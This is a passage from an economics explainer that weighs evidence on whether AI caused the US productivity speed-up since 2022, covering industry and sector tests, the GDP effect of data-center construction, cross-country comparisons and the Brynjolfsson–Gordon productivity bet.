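Brynjolfsson claims that the payoff from AI became visible in 2025, while Luck's industry productivity figures end in 2024. Luck did not find an effect of AI, which suggests that AI was not the main cause of the speed-up in the two or three years before 2025, but doesn't refute Brynjolfsson's claim about 2025 itself.

The industry test can rule out a large AI effect more easily than a small one. Suppose AI had caused the whole 0.7-point speed-up, and all of it came from industries with 30 percent of total hours. Productivity growth in those industries would have risen by 2.3 points, which the test would have a good chance of detecting. If AI had added only 0.1 points nationally, growth in those industries would have risen by 0.3 points, and ordinary differences between industries could easily hide that.

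Luck overstates his findings when he says he can rule out the effects that official forecasts now assume. CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and all six of his measures could miss an effect that small.

The 2025 TFP figures for major industries are now out, so researchers can extend the test by a year. If Brynjolfsson is right, AI exposure should start to predict productivity gains in the 2025 figures, even after controlling for surplus labor. The length of the speed-up will also help distinguish the two explanations, because firms can work off a surplus only once. For hoarding to explain 0.7 points of extra growth a year since mid-2022, firms must have started with about 3 percent more labor than they needed. If the speed-up lasts until the end of 2028, that figure rises to about 4.5 percent. Each further year of fast growth makes hoarding less plausible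 as the main cause.

### Syverson's comparison of sectors

In an Economic Innovation Group paper, Syverson also looked for AI's effect across sectors, but he used a different design and got a slightly more favorable result. He weighted each sector's productivity growth by its share of total hours and took adoption rates from a 2025 Census Bureau survey. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and accommodation and food services.

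The link between AI adoption and faster productivity growth across sectors is positive but weak enough to be chance. Excluding retail strengthens it, but there is always some sector whose removal would do that. Retail's gain also shows that something other than AI can raise productivity in a large sector.

His data run a year later than Luck's, which might explain the difference if AI's effect began in 2025. But the positive link he finds is suggestive at best. His recent period starts in 2019, so most of it came before firms used generative AI. The sectors with high adoption are also ones in which many people could work from home during the pandemic, which may have affected productivity separately. And because he measures adoption in 2025, some sectors may have adopted AI because they were already growing fast.

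Syverson's argument from timing is stronger. Productivity growth sped up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. He therefore doubts that AI was the sole initial cause. The surge in new businesses and job changes as the pandemic eased is a better candidate because it happened at the right time. Workers who change jobs often move to firms where they are more productive.

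But that surge can't easily explain why the speed-up has lasted. Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026) say few people now switch jobs, and one thinks this is holding productivity back. Syverson accepts that AI may have taken over from an earlier cause. By 2025, AI investment was large enough to be obvious in national statistics, and he thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the speed-up continues.

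Older forms of AI could have contributed earlier. Daniel Rock, one of Syverson's coauthors on the J-curve, thinks the AI now appearing in the productivity statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up. This would fit the timing better, but then the recent figures would provide little evidence about the effects of chatbots and AI agents.

### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

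AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it productively, because building a data center is itself economic activity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom that accompanied the construction. He described the signs of productivity gains from using AI as "debatable and not large".

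Both effects work through spending. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, explains that firms invest heavily because each wants to be among the first with a successful AI product, and that stockholders spend more because rising share prices make them wealthier.

The construction effect is small because most of the money goes to imports. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, puts the capital investment that the major AI firms committed to in 2025 at roughly $300 billion, or about 1 percent of US GDP. If 70 percent of that pays for imported equipment, $90 billion remains, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. This is a rough check, since the firms don't spend all their money in the United States and would have invested some of it anyway.

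Furman's 0.3 percent is a rise in the level of GDP, so spread over three years it adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Data center investment can also raise measured labor productivity because, as *Productivity Bite* points out, it needs little labor per dollar of output. If the extra output had required no additional hours, business productivity would be about 0.4 percent higher. Productivity has risen about 3 percent above its old path since mid-2022, so data center construction explains at most an eighth of the gain.

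Extra spending by stockholders should raise productivity less, because firms usually need more hours of work to meet the demand. This spending can also reverse. AI-related shares fell again on December 4, according to Yardeni, and a lasting fall would remove some of the 0.6 percent even if the technology kept improving.

In mid-2026, firms used AI for about 1.4 percent of all tasks, according to figures gathered by Korinek and colleagues. If AI raised productivity on those tasks by 35 percent, as in their modest scenario, TFP would be about 0.25 percent higher than without AI, with labor earning 60 percent of income (0.014 × 0.60 × 0.30, where 0.30 is the logarithm of 1.35). Even if AI more than doubled productivity on those tasks, the gain would be about 0.7 percent.

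Neither figure comes close to 3 percent. Together with the construction effect, they suggest that AI accounts for between a fifth and a third of the extra productivity since mid-2022, though the upper end requires very large gains on every task. The estimate covers only AI that people use through systems such as Claude and excludes older machine learning.

Pay is another reason for caution. Real hourly compensation rose by only 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as fast as productivity, and labor's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI replacing workers could produce this pattern, but so could firms raising prices faster than wages, and labor's share was already falling before generative AI existed.

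### Is productivity rising in other rich countries?

If firms' use of AI were behind the American speed-up, other rich countries should eventually see one too, since most of their firms can buy the same models. Britain's output per hour rose slightly faster than America's in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but British data on hours are unreliable, and a single year is not enough to show that other rich economies share the speed-up.

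*Productivity Bite* suggests comparing the United States with Europe over the coming years. American firms adopted computers faster than European firms from the mid-1990s, so faster American growth would fit a repeat of that episode. But someone who believes in an AI boom could attribute slower European growth to slow adoption, or equal growth to the global spread of AI. The comparison will be useful only if it includes data on how much firms in each country use AI.

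### A bet on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson has publicly bet the economist Robert Gordon that US nonfarm business productivity will grow by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a coauthor and business partner of Brynjolfsson, gives the terms. Gordon thought such fast growth unlikely because, by his figures, productivity growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s.

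Brynjolfsson is ahead, with an average of 2.2 percent through the third quarter of 2026. For the ten-year average to fall to 1.8 percent, growth would have to average about 1 percent over the remaining 13 quarters:

(10 × 1.8 − 6.75 × 2.2) ÷ 3.25 ≈ 1.0

If the underlying trend has returned to 1.5 percent and quarterly swings stay at 2.5 points, Brynjolfsson still has almost a four-in-five chance of winning his bet, so a win would be poor evidence of a lasting break from trend. The 1.8 percent threshold is also below the average since 1947, and the bet doesn't require AI to be the cause.

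Revisions could still make the result close. If they lowered the average for this decade so far by 0.32 points, as they did for 2000–15, it would fall to just under 1.9 percent, and Brynjolfsson would need growth of about 1.6 percent a year until the end of 2029 to win.
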